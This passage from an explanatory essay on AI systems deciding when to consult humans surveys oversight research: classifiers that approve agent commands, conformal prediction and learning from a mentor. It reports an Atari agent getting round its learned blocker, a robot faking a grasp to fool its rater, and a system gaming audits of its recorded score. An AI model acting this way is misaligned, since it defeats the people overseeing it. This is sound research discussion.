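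The other reason is that the predictor needs data, though a sophisticated one may need very little. Anyone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can predict that the speaker would object to a plan that involves dropping them, without having seen past cases of dropped boxes. A weaker predictor may have to consult people regularly, though many similar systems can share the answers.

On this view, a falling consultation rate is therefore harmless if the predictor has improved, and Christiano suggests a way to check. People would record the circumstances of a decision, deliberate about it at length, and then compare how well the machine and a person working under normal time pressure predict their conclusion. If the machine does better, he thinks the objection to automated decisions is substantially weaker. He would accept this even for the most common human rights objections to autonomous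 weapons, although he worries more that such weapons would make killing cheap. The test is useful because it measures competence directly, without relying on the system's confidence or on how often it asks.

### Ten barrels

Christiano defended the idea in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects small flaws in the design of a powerful AI to be far more dangerous than Christiano does. They discussed a "genie", an AI that carries out short-term orders and consults people as it goes. Christiano's "pseudo-genie" consults people only with a small probability and otherwise acts on its predictions of their answers.

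Christiano made two claims about the pseudo-genie. The weak claim is that it will cause a catastrophe only if it mispredicts a person or if the original genie would have caused one too. The strong claim is that, if the person behaves sensibly, the misprediction would have to seem obviously and badly wrong. The strong claim is more reassuring because a capable system should rarely make obvious blunders.

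Yudkowsky (2015) accepts the weak claim as long as replacing the person changes nothing else. It could change something else if, for example, the person's answer to the hundredth question depends on having seen the first 99. A person consulted only when a rare coin flip calls for it probably won't have seen them, unlike someone consulted every time.

Yudkowsky objects to the strong claim with a story about ten barrels that a person can look inside and an AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth holds white balls, but the AI predicts "red". The person is appalled at such an obvious error, though the prediction was reasonable given what the AI knew. The barrels stand for aspects of human judgement that earlier answers don't settle. Yudkowsky argues that people should stay involved precisely because a reasonable prediction may be wrong in some critical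 new case.

A confidence threshold would not reliably close this gap. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next barrel is red after n red ones is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After nine red barrels, that is 10/11, or about 91%, so a system with a threshold of 95% would ask about the tenth and discover the white balls. But if the first 19 barrels had been red and the twentieth white, the system's confidence would be just over 95%. It would predict "red" without asking, and a random audit would catch the error only if it happened to select that barrel.

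Yudkowsky also worries that predictions can each be reasonable but go wrong together. Suppose a person would make a certain important remark in about one of every 100 rounds of instructions. The best guess for any single round is that the person won't make it, so a system that always acts on the best guess will never act as if they had. But if the rounds are independent, a real person would go all 100 without making the remark only about 37% of the time. Drawing predictions at random, in proportion to their probability, would get the frequency right but could put the remark in the wrong round. Yudkowsky expects Christiano to reply that a good predictor would assign the remark a higher probability as the rounds went by. He thinks this reply helps less when there is no final round and things slowly get worse over a million rounds.

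Christiano claims only that an AI that works well with human involvement can be turned into one that works well with little of it, given good enough predictions of people. Yudkowsky mostly agrees, provided that "good enough" means "really actually accurate" and not merely reasonable given the data. He thinks the conversion would then take much less effort than building the original AI. But he expects that most of the AIs worth building won't predict people that reliably at the most critical moments.

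Christiano answers that mispredictions would mostly lead to ordinary, regrettable mistakes, and that even a crude model of people is enough to foresee that they don't want to die. This is persuasive for mistakes that people can notice and undo. The barrel example shows that a good record doesn't guarantee the next prediction will be right, but it doesn't show how often white barrels turn up or how much harm they do. Christiano also made this problem a research aim. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), the summary of a $50,000 grant to him, the project was to study how to avoid harm from wrong predictions and how people could oversee matters too complex for them to reason about unaided.

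### An early test on Atari games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested a simpler form of the idea, in which a classifier learned to predict when a person would step in. The agents were far weaker than today's, but the experiment's main failure still matters. The researchers wanted an agent to learn by reinforcement, meaning by trying actions and collecting rewards, without ever making certain mistakes. For about four and a half hours, one of them watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked any action about to cause a "catastrophe". They then trained the classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate those decisions. The Blocker took over from the person and oversaw the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

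| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result under the Blocker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | no catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | shooting the player's own defensive barriers | no catastrophes |
| Road Runner | losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 without oversight |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it hadn't been trained on, including one that had earlier been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

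Road Runner was harder because the agent could score more by dying at the right moment, which let it repeat part of the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and deaths stayed rare for most of the training. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way, which was to move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker, which presumably had been trained on few frames like these, did not intervene, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. This cut the average death rate by a factor of 20, to the figure in the table.

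The learner itself caused this distribution shift. Through ordinary trial and error, the agent found situations the Blocker misjudged, and the rewards kept it there. A Blocker that passes every test on the first few hours of play can therefore fail later, even if nobody changes the game. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further periods of oversight as the agent's behaviour changes. Random audits would have served a similar purpose, but at a rate of 0.001%, a person would have seen only about one in 100,000 of the new deaths.

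Skilled agents still needed the Blocker. In a comparison run, agents received large penalties for catastrophes, but nothing blocked their actions. They learned to avoid most catastrophes but never stopped causing them entirely. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic move kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3, so it had to repeat the mistake to relearn to avoid it.

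Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human time the method needs:

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person takes per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to a little over four hours. But ρ was low only because the untrained agent kept attempting catastrophes. Once it had learned to avoid them, ρ rose to about 100,000. Starting with an agent that careful would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days of watching, to teach the Blocker one very simple rule. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, they put the cost at a year or more.

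The formula implies a problem for any system that learns from its mistakes. As the agent improves, each hour of supervision yields fewer examples of what to avoid, so learning about the remaining dangers takes more hours, just as people become more inclined to stop looking.

### A classifier that approves commands

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a more recent system similar to the Blocker, a language model that checks a coding agent's commands as "a substitute for a human approver". It reads the user's messages and the proposed command, and judges whether the user authorised the action. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't argue it into a bad decision. Unlike the Blocker, it works mainly from written instructions.

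The company's study of paid testers included a comparison close to the one Christiano proposed. Anthropic reported that the testers refused 13.6% of the clearly dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. Careful people would presumably have refused nearly all of them, so the result supports Christiano's expectation that a machine's predictions can match considered human judgement better than a hurried person's decisions do.

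The classifier did less well on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, letting 17% of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. Yudkowsky's barrels illustrate this kind of mistake about what a particular person wants. Anthropic advises against using the classifier in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

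### Supervision after deployment

Christiano's scheme requires people to stay available as long as the system runs, and to answer often if conditions change quickly. In Arbital's *Synthesizing training data*, he looks for a way to avoid this. The system might train every morning and work unsupervised for the rest of the day, while a second model stops it if a case looks too unlike the training data. But no training example could show today's date, so the second model would reject any picture containing a calendar. Christiano then considers generating realistic examples of tomorrow's cases for people to label in advance. He calls this approach "not very good" and offers it only as a sign that the problem isn't impossible in theory.

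In *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, Jaan Tallinn and Richard Ngo accept the need for continued supervision and build their proposal on it. They favour AI systems that carry out tasks on request and infer what people want, but have no lasting goals beyond those tasks. Developers can't anticipate everything people will use such systems for, or collect enough examples in advance, so Tallinn and Ngo want to treat training and deployment as one continuing cycle. Users would report misunderstandings and actions that nobody asked for, and developers would use the reports to train later versions. Tallinn and Ngo think users' evaluations of even a small fraction of the system's behaviour could be more informative than guessing at approval from clicks.

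They rely partly on experiments with reward models, which learn to imitate human evaluations and then score an agent's behaviour in place of people. These models can let an agent learn a lot from a little human feedback. But when people stopped providing new feedback, agents eventually found undesirable behaviour that still scored highly, much as the Road Runner agent found its corner. This is good evidence against ending consultation altogether, at least where the agent is still learning from the predicted judgements.

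Consulting people more often doesn't help if they approve the wrong thing. Tallinn and Ngo describe an experiment in which a person rewarded a simulated robot for grasping a ball. The robot learned to hold its claw between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. A perfect predictor of that person's judgement would have predicted approval, and a random audit by the same person would have confirmed the prediction. Tallinn and Ngo expect such deception to get harder to spot as AI becomes more capable, and think people will eventually need other AI systems to help them supervise.

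A system could also aim for a good recorded score instead of an accurate prediction. Dai at first thought a simple and secure scoring program would rule this out, but changed position after an objection from the researcher Alex Turner. A system that aims for the recorded score will behave exactly like one that aims for accuracy in any audit where it has no chance to tamper with the scoring, so random audits won't reveal the difference until it gets that chance.

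Christiano concedes in his essay that every kind of oversight requires the system to "go along with it", because a flexible system that wanted to cut people out would have many opportunities. The predictor is one more thing that can fail, alongside the communication channel and the person's understanding of the situation. He thinks the best hope is to build systems with no motive to cut people out, but he doesn't regard that as a solved problem. In an interview described in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

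## The view that a system should act alone only under a proved limit on error

Yudkowsky's barrel example shows that a good record doesn't guarantee that a system's next decision will be right. Some researchers therefore state their assumptions about the cases and people the system will deal with, and prove a limit on how often it will be wrong or how much harm it will do. The system then asks for help whenever acting alone could exceed that limit. Critics mostly accept the mathematics, but they doubt that the assumptions hold once a system is in use and that people can handle all the requests.

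### Acting only when all the remaining rules agree

The strictest guarantee allows no errors. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a learner that may answer "I don't know" but must be accurate whenever it gives any other answer. The number of times it can decline to answer must also have a limit known in advance.

Their simplest method starts with a list of candidate rules and crosses off the wrong ones. Suppose a firm requires a manager's approval for invoices above a certain limit. The software knows only that the limit is a multiple of $100, from $100 to $800, so it starts with eight candidate rules. All eight agree that a $50 invoice needs no approval, so the software acts alone. They disagree about a $450 invoice, so it asks whether approval is needed. If the answer is yes, the software crosses off the four rules with limits of $500 or more and never again needs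 to ask that question about an invoice over $400.

Because the software asks only when the surviving rules disagree, every answer removes at least one of them. With eight rules, it therefore asks at most seven times. It asks all seven times if the true limit is $800 and invoices arrive for $150, $250 and so on up to $750, since each answer then removes only one rule. The software also never makes a mistake, because the true rule always survives and the software acts alone only when all the surviving rules agree. Both results hold for any invoices in any order, so they still hold if the mix of invoices changes.

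But the true rule has to be on the list. Suppose the firm also requires approval for every new vendor, whatever the amount, and none of the eight rules includes this. The software will still ask at most seven times, but its answers may be wrong. Once only one rule is left, no other rule can disagree with it, so the software stops asking, whether or not that rule is right. It then lets small invoices from new vendors through without approval. Li and colleagues left open the problem of a missing true rule.

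Knowing the form of the rule can save many requests. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, one regular at a bar starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other regular is there to keep the peace. With ten regulars, a learner that memorises the outcome for every possible group may need 1,024 requests, while one that considers the 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker needs at most 89.

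Never making a mistake can also require a great many requests for help. If answers are noisy, the learner has to average many of them. By Li and colleagues' formula, estimating a single probability to within 0.05, with at most a 5% chance of a larger error, can take 738 requests. In another case, an invoice needs approval only if several conditions all hold, and the learner doesn't know which of 40 possible conditions matter. A learner that guesses "no" when unsure and finds out the right answer afterwards makes at most 41 mistakes, while one that may not make mistakes can need something like a million requests.

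### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction limits the share of errors instead of ruling them out. It needs no list of rules and works with any model's confidence scores, even badly calibrated ones.

A developer collects N cases with known right answers that the model hasn't trained on. For each case, the developer calculates how badly the model did,

κ = 1 − (the model's confidence score for the right answer),

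and sorts the results from smallest to largest. If ε is the share of errors the developer will tolerate, the cutoff q̂ is the value in position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. In a new case, the system keeps every option with a confidence score of at least 1 − q̂. If exactly one option survives, the system can act on it. Otherwise, it asks.

Suppose there are nine test cases, and the model gave the correct answers scores of 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.15. The values of κ run from 0.03 to 0.85. For a tolerance of 20%, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest κ is 0.60, so the system keeps every option that scores at least 0.40. If a new invoice has three possible codes with scores of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, the system keeps only the first and acts on it. If the scores are 0.48, 0.45 and 0.07, it keeps the first two and a clerk has to choose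 between them.

The proof assumes that the nine test cases and the new one come from the same source. The new case's κ is then equally likely to hold any of the ten places when all ten are sorted, so it has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight smallest. Whenever it is, the right answer passes the cutoff. This holds even if the model is poor, but more options then tend to pass and the system asks more often.

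The number of test cases limits how strict the guarantee can be. Nine cases can't support a tolerance of 5%, because the threshold would have to be the tenth-ranked of only nine values. That tolerance needs at least 19 cases, and a tolerance of one in a million needs at least 999,999. Conformal prediction is therefore better suited to limiting errors that people can occasionally accept than to preventing disasters.

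### A robot that asks which bowl

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model lists four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then scores each option by answering a multiple-choice question about which is right. The system drops the low-scoring options, and if more than one is left, it asks the person to choose.

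The researchers set the cutoff with 400 examples, which took between an hour and a half and four hours to label. For tasks with several steps, they scored each sequence by its weakest step, so the limit on errors covered the entire task.

| Task | Target | Right plans | Tasks completed | How often it needed help | Tasks completed without any help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting toy food, several steps | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials | 38% |
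| Handling objects in a kitchen, one step | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials | 51% |

The plans met both targets, but fewer tasks succeeded in the kitchen because the robot could not always carry out the chosen step. The proof covers only the choice of step, and it assumes that the person always answers correctly. A simpler method, which keeps adding options until their scores reach a chosen total, got about the same results but needed help in every sorting trial and in 81% of the kitchen trials.

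The guarantee also covers tasks in which a person helped. In the sorting experiment, the robot worked without help in only 8% of trials, and the target failure rate was 25% of all trials, so the guarantee would have held even if the robot had failed every trial it did alone. A system that handles half its cases alone under a 5% overall limit could be wrong in up to 10% of those it handles alone. A firm that wants a limit on errors in unreviewed cases has to ask for that separately.

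Ren and colleagues also tested a weaker language model on the kitchen tasks, without the physical robot. This model tended to pick the last two options whatever they were. Its plans still met the target, but it needed help 86% of the time. Under this design, a worse model leads to more requests instead of more errors, so if the target stays the same and the assumptions hold, a falling request rate is good evidence that the model has improved or that the instructions have become clearer.

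### Why learning from hard cases can break the proof

Conformal prediction requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning every order of the old and new cases is equally likely. Independent random draws from an unchanging source meet this condition. A system that learns from its own requests can violate it in at least two ways.

The cases that people answer are not a random sample. Suppose the invoice firm allows 5% errors and calculates, from 200 hard cases that clerks have labelled, that it should keep every code that scores at least 0.30. Of the next 1,000 invoices, 200 are hard and 800 are easy. The right code falls below the cutoff for about ten of the hard ones, as intended. But if the model is confidently wrong about 80 of the easy ones and gives their right codes a score of only 0.02, the system drops those codes too. The right code is then missing for about 90 invoices, or 9%, which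 exceeds the 5% limit. The cutoff did not account for these confident errors because the 200 labelled cases included none.

Training on the test cases also invalidates the proof. A model usually does better on cases it has trained on than on new ones, so a new case is more likely to rank near the bottom instead of being equally likely to take any place. The developer can keep some cases out of training, but then each answer from a clerk improves either the model or the cutoff, not both. The developer also has to recalculate the cutoff whenever the model changes, because its scores change too.

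### Adjusting the cutoff as answers arrive

Another approach drops the assumption that cases come from an unchanging source. The system starts with any cutoff, widens it after an error and narrows it a little after a success. One such rule, called quantile tracking, is

new q = q + γ(err − α),

where γ sets the size of the adjustments, err is 1 if the right answer fell outside the set of options and 0 if it didn't, and α is the target share of errors. With γ at 0.1 and α at 10%, an error raises q by 0.09 and a success lowers it by 0.01. One error therefore cancels out nine successes. Since q can't drift up or down without limit, the share of errors has to approach 10% in the long run, whatever the cases are and however they change.

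This rule needs the right answer in every case, which a robot working mostly alone won't get. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues adapt it to occasional feedback in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024). They divide each adjustment by the chance that a person would respond in that case. If this chance is one in five, each answer counts five times as much, so an error raises q by 0.45 and a success lowers it by 0.05. When nobody answers, q stays the same. The chance can't be zero, because the rule divides by it, so somebody has to check at least a few of the cases in which the robot is confident, much as Christiano's coin would require.

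In a simulation by Zhao and colleagues, a robot learned to carry a cup to a place its teacher preferred. The teacher volunteered feedback in 20% of steps, and the robot could ask for more. When the teacher began to prefer a different place, the share of steps with feedback rose from about 20% to about 60% with the new method. It reached only about 30% with an older method, which asks for help when several copies of the robot's policy disagree and a second test also indicates trouble. All the copies had learned from the same outdated demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues also taught a real robot arm to wipe a whiteboard in a straight line and then switched to a zigzag, and again the new method asked for more help. But when they changed the robot's starting position instead of the teacher's wishes, the new method did about as well as the older ones.

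It is a good sign when a system asks for help more often after its knowledge goes out of date, but the proof covers less than the experiments suggest. It limits how often the teacher's action falls outside a range around the robot's own action. The robot asks for help when that range exceeds a width the researchers set by hand. The limit applies only to the long-run average, so errors can cluster just after a change. In the simulation, the teacher's action fell outside the range up to 40% of the time after the switch, and the rate then settled at about 20%.

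The long run that the proof covers may also be longer than a robot works. With an answer at every step, scores between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.1, the proof guarantees an error rate within 1.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 steps, but only within 11 points after 100. The robot in the simulation reset its range at the start of every episode, and each attempt at the task lasted at most 100 steps. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real robots work for a limited time and rely on their experiments to show that the method is useful over such periods.

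### CARE

In *Careful Judge*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) try to keep a proved limit on error while their system learns from the cases it sends to people. The system, CARE, makes yes-or-no decisions.

1. An inexpensive AI model gives an answer and a confidence score.
2. A second model adjusts both, based on how the AI's past answers differed from people's.
3. If the adjusted confidence is above a threshold, the system acts. Otherwise, it asks a person, whose answer becomes the final decision.
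4. The system uses the person's answer to improve the second model and to recalculate the threshold.

The second model can apply what it learns about one case to similar ones. For example, if the AI misjudges a pedestrian's intention at one intersection, a correction can change its predictions for similar intersections.

To avoid testing a model on cases it has trained on, CARE trains several copies of it. Each copy leaves out a different part of the labelled cases and is tested on that part, so every labelled case can be used for both training and testing. CARE also weights the labelled cases to correct for how it selected them. In the simplest version, a case that had a 10% chance of review counts ten times as much as one that was certain to be reviewed. When the chance of review has changed over time, CARE calculates the weights by replaying its past decisions with the cases in a different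 order.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong final decision stays at or below the chosen limit at every moment, even as the model changes. They assume that the cases are independent draws from one unchanging source and that people always answer correctly. Zhao and colleagues' limit holds even if the world changes, but it covers only the long-run average. CARE's limit applies at every step, provided the kinds of cases stay the same.

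The researchers tested CARE on four safety benchmarks, using the benchmarks' labels in place of human answers. In the driving test, these labels came from a more accurate simulation. The table shows CARE's results with a 5% limit on errors, next to those of a method that also sets a threshold by conformal prediction but doesn't learn from the answers.

| Benchmark | Decision | CARE's error rate | Cases CARE sent to a person | Cases sent without learning |
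| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nuPlan | Will a simulated car come within a second of a collision? | 4.36% | 26.6% | 50.3% |
| HateBench | Is a piece of AI-written text hate speech? | 3.71% | 21.5% | 54.0% |
| iSafetyBench | Does a workplace video show a hazard? | 3.79% | 21.7% | 57.1% |
| ASIMOV | Should a robot carry out an instruction right away? | 4.76% | 50.8% | 90.5% |

Stricter limits lead to many more requests for help. On nuPlan, CARE sent 12.4% of cases to a person under a 10% limit on error and 74.6% under a 1% limit. Its error rate under the 1% limit was 0.70%.

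CARE asked for help less often over time, and the adjusted model got better. In the first 1,000 nuPlan cases, CARE asked for help in 43.8%, and the model would have been wrong in 13.1% without help. In the last 1,000, these figures were 25.6% and 8.6%. On HateBench, requests fell from 41.4% to 16.8%, and the model's error rate without help fell from 14.3% to 9.4%. This is unusually direct evidence that a system asked less because it had become more competent. The researchers could measure the model's errors without help because they had the right answer for every case, including the ones CARE handled alone.

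Learning useful corrections early also reduced requests for help. On ASIMOV, the researchers compared the full system with a simpler version that makes only linear corrections. After 500 cases, the full system was asking for help on about 47.4% of cases and the simpler one on about 65.6%. Their models were about equally accurate by the end, but over the whole run the full system asked for help on an average of 50.8% of cases, compared with 57.9% for the simpler version.

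Like calibration, the guarantee holds only on average, so the error rate could still be high in one group. That didn't happen on nuPlan, where the researchers divided the cases into six groups by how close and how unpredictable the traffic was. CARE's error rate was between 3.0% and 4.5% in every group, while the error rate of the method without learning was over 5% in two of them. CARE asked about more than half the cases in one of the most dangerous groups and only about a tenth in one of the safest.

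The experiments don't quite test the system in the proof. The exact weights take too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues approximated them. The system they tested also sent people only the cases below its threshold, so confident cases had no chance of review. This exposes it to one-sided feedback, in which a system learns the right answer only when it asks. The main text reports that errors stayed below every limit, but the appendix shows a few small exceptions. On HateBench, for example, the error rate was 1.02% against a 1% limit, and with one of the eight AI models it was 5.31% against a 5% limit. These differences are small enough to be chance.

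### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A limit on the share of errors gives little protection if a single error can be catastrophic. A system with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe at each decision has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without one, and almost no chance of getting through 10,000. Nor can the system learn by trial and error, because it can't learn from a mistake that destroys it. Several researchers have therefore studied systems that learn about danger by asking a mentor, a person or a safe existing program that can show them what to do.

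Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an idealised agent that gives a probability to each of many theories of how the world works. It takes the most probable theories until their probabilities add up to, say, 95%, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case outcome under those theories.

Suppose two theories with a combined probability of 90% give a new plan a value of 0.9 and the usual plan a value of 0.6. A third theory, with a probability of 8%, gives the new plan 0.1 and the usual one 0.5. An agent that went by the average would choose the new plan. The pessimistic agent ignores the remaining theories, which share 2% of its belief, and compares the plans by their worst cases under the other three. It chooses the usual plan, because its worst case is 0.5 and the new plan's is 0.1.

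An agent this cautious would explore very little, so it sometimes lets the mentor choose. To decide when, it picks a theory of the world and a theory of the mentor at random, weighted by their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do if both were true. It lets the mentor choose if this result beats the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the chance of asking goes to zero over time, while the agent's expected results become at least as good as the mentor's. They also show that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that hasn't happened before. Its designers don't need to be able to describe the event, which is attractive because nobody can list every possible disaster. However, the same pessimism could keep the agent from doing something good for the first time, and the protection against an event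 ends if the mentor ever causes it.

The proofs assume that the agent's candidates include both the true theory of the world and the mentor's true way of acting. Li and colleagues' list of rules has the same weakness. Cohen and Hutter make the assumption easier to accept by allowing an enormous list, such as every theory that a computer program can express in a certain way, but no computer could do the calculations for a list that long.

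Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid that calculation by assuming that similar situations call for similar actions. If the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it must be almost as safe in a similar one. In symbols, for any situations x and x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

where μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, π(x) is what the mentor would do in situation x, and L is a fixed number. They measure the agent by its chance of getting through all its decisions safely, compared with the mentor's chance.

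They first prove that this assumption alone isn't enough. In their example, each situation is a point on a line divided into many short sections. One of two actions is safe in each section, and knowing which one tells the agent nothing about the next section. If the agent's request rate goes to zero, there can be so many sections that it never asks about most of them and has to guess, often wrongly. Each wrong guess is slightly dangerous, but together they make catastrophe almost certain in the worst case, even though the mentor would have avoided it.

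The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn. The agent asks for help at random, with a fixed probability, which keeps its mistakes rare. It also asks when the mentor has never shown it the planned action in a similar enough situation, which keeps each mistake from being very dangerous. These two rules resemble Christiano's coin and Chernova and Veloso's distance test, but here there is a proof that together they make both the request rate and the agent's extra chance of catastrophe go to zero as the number of decisions grows.

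However, the request rate may fall extremely slowly. If each situation is described by n numbers and the agent makes T decisions, the main factor in the proved limit on the request rate is T to the power −1/(4n + 2). The table leaves out the other factors, so it shows how the limit scales, not how often a real system would ask for help.

| Numbers describing a situation | Main factor for a million decisions | How many times more decisions it takes to halve it |
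| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 64 |
| 2 | 25% | 1,024 |
| 10 | 72% | about 4.4 trillion |

A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so the proof gives no practical assurance that a system using such images would ask for help less often within a human lifetime, though an actual system might do far better than the limit.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that have to do useful work as well as avoid disaster. It illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two unmarked doors, one leading to permanent success and the other to permanent failure. An agent that has to learn by trying can only guess, but a mentor can point to the right door. The paper proves that, under similar assumptions, an agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor and its rate of asking for help both go to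 zero, even if it never meets exactly the same situation twice.

It also identifies a gap in earlier guarantees about results, including Cohen and Hutter's. Those guarantees compare the agent with the mentor starting from the agent's current position. An agent that has gone through the wrong door would count as doing well, because by then the mentor couldn't do any better. Plaut and colleagues start both from the beginning, so choosing the wrong door counts against the agent.

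All of these results are relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor may become just as reckless and still satisfy the theorem. The mentor must also follow a fixed policy, unlike the supervisors in the earlier experiments with the coding agent and the grocery robot. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is nearly always safe in some use of AI, it may be better not to use AI there.

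### Too many requests, and assumptions that nobody can check

The practical objection to this approach is that it requires too much human help for guarantees that may not apply. To succeed in three quarters of its sorting trials, KnowNo needed a person's help in 92% of them. CARE needed help in about three quarters of the nuPlan cases to keep errors under 1%, a rate many firms would still find too high for collisions. A supervisor who gets that many requests may start approving them too readily, as Anthropic's testers did, and the assumption that people answer correctly would then also fail.

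The assumptions are also hardest to check when they matter most. An invoice system can't detect from its own data that the true rule is missing from its list, and a delivery robot can't predict that next month's streets will differ from the ones it was tested on. The assumption about similar situations is hard to verify too. A metal bowl and a plastic one can look almost the same to a camera, but only the plastic one is safe in a microwave. A description that includes the material would distinguish them, but somebody has to know that the material matters.

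Supporters can reply that the sorting robot had good reason to ask often, since it completed only 38% of its tasks without help. CARE shows that learning can cut requests by roughly half without giving up the target. Plaut and colleagues also point out that a person is already present in many high-stakes jobs, such as surgery with a doctor in charge or driving with a backup driver.

The reply about assumptions is only partly convincing. Writing the assumptions down does help, because operators then know what to watch for. If a proof assumes that the mix of cases stays the same, for instance, a new type of invoice is a reason to recalculate the cutoff. Operators can also audit decisions at random. If 300 randomly chosen decisions contain no errors, an operator can be about 95% confident that the error rate for such decisions is below 1%, without assuming anything about the model. But then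 much of the assurance comes from the audits, and the proof mainly provides a sensible rule for when to ask for help.

Random audits come too late to prevent catastrophes, as with Christiano's coin, so the operator has to either rely on the mentor and assume that similar situations are similarly safe, or require a person's approval every time.

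## The view that rarer supervision becomes worse supervision

The proofs in the previous section assume that people answer correctly, however rarely the system asks them. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gave reasons to expect that people get worse at stepping in the less often they have to do it. The paper was about control rooms in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. If its argument also holds for systems that learn from human help, a falling request rate can weaken supervision even when the system has become more competent.

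### What automation leaves to the operator

Designers who regard operators as inefficient and unreliable automate as much of the work as they can. The operators keep the tasks that the designers don't know how to automate, and must also monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argues that automating the rest of the job takes away what operators need for monitoring and taking over.

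One problem with rarer supervision is that operators lose practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly, in a few actions, while a novice tends to send it swinging around the target. The skill fades with disuse, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a novice. Operators also take over mostly when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Diagnosing a fault takes knowledge of how the plant behaves, and people gain and keep that knowledge by using it. Bainbridge reports a worry that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack their skills.

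Operators also lose their up-to-date knowledge of the process. In manually controlled plants, some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over in a hurry doesn't have that time and must make decisions with very little information.

Watching is no easier, since according to studies Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log is a classic way to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

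A system that learns from its requests adds to the problem because it tends to take over the easier ones first. At the invoice firm, clerks used to handle 2,000 invoices a month and now handle 500. Suppose they miscoded 1% of the 1,500 invoices the system has taken over and miscode 6% of the 500 that remain. Their error rate then rises from 2.25% to 6%, although no clerk has become worse. Suppose lack of practice raises it further, to 8%. Under the formula for fallible reviewers, an error rate of 2.25% gives a threshold of about 0.93, and one of 8% gives 0.87. The firm would therefore save money by sending its clerks even fewer invoices, which would give them even less practice.

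### Looking for something rare

When a system asks for help, people know where to look. It doesn't ask when it is confident but wrong, so people have to find those errors among many correct decisions. The errors become rarer as the system improves, and psychologists have found that people often miss things because they are rare (the low-prevalence effect).

In a typical experiment, people search many displays for a target, such as a letter T among Ls or a weapon in an X-rayed bag, and the researchers change how often a target appears. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets appeared in 1% to 30% of displays instead of about half, people became much more inclined to answer that no target was present, by about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell a target from other objects did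 not change reliably, so they mainly wanted more evidence before reporting one. In earlier experiments the paper cites, the share of targets missed rose from 10% to 30% or 40% as targets became rarer.

The true effect is probably smaller than this average. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may reflect publication bias. The shift was also larger when people learned after each display whether they had been right, and many workplaces don't give such feedback. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices.

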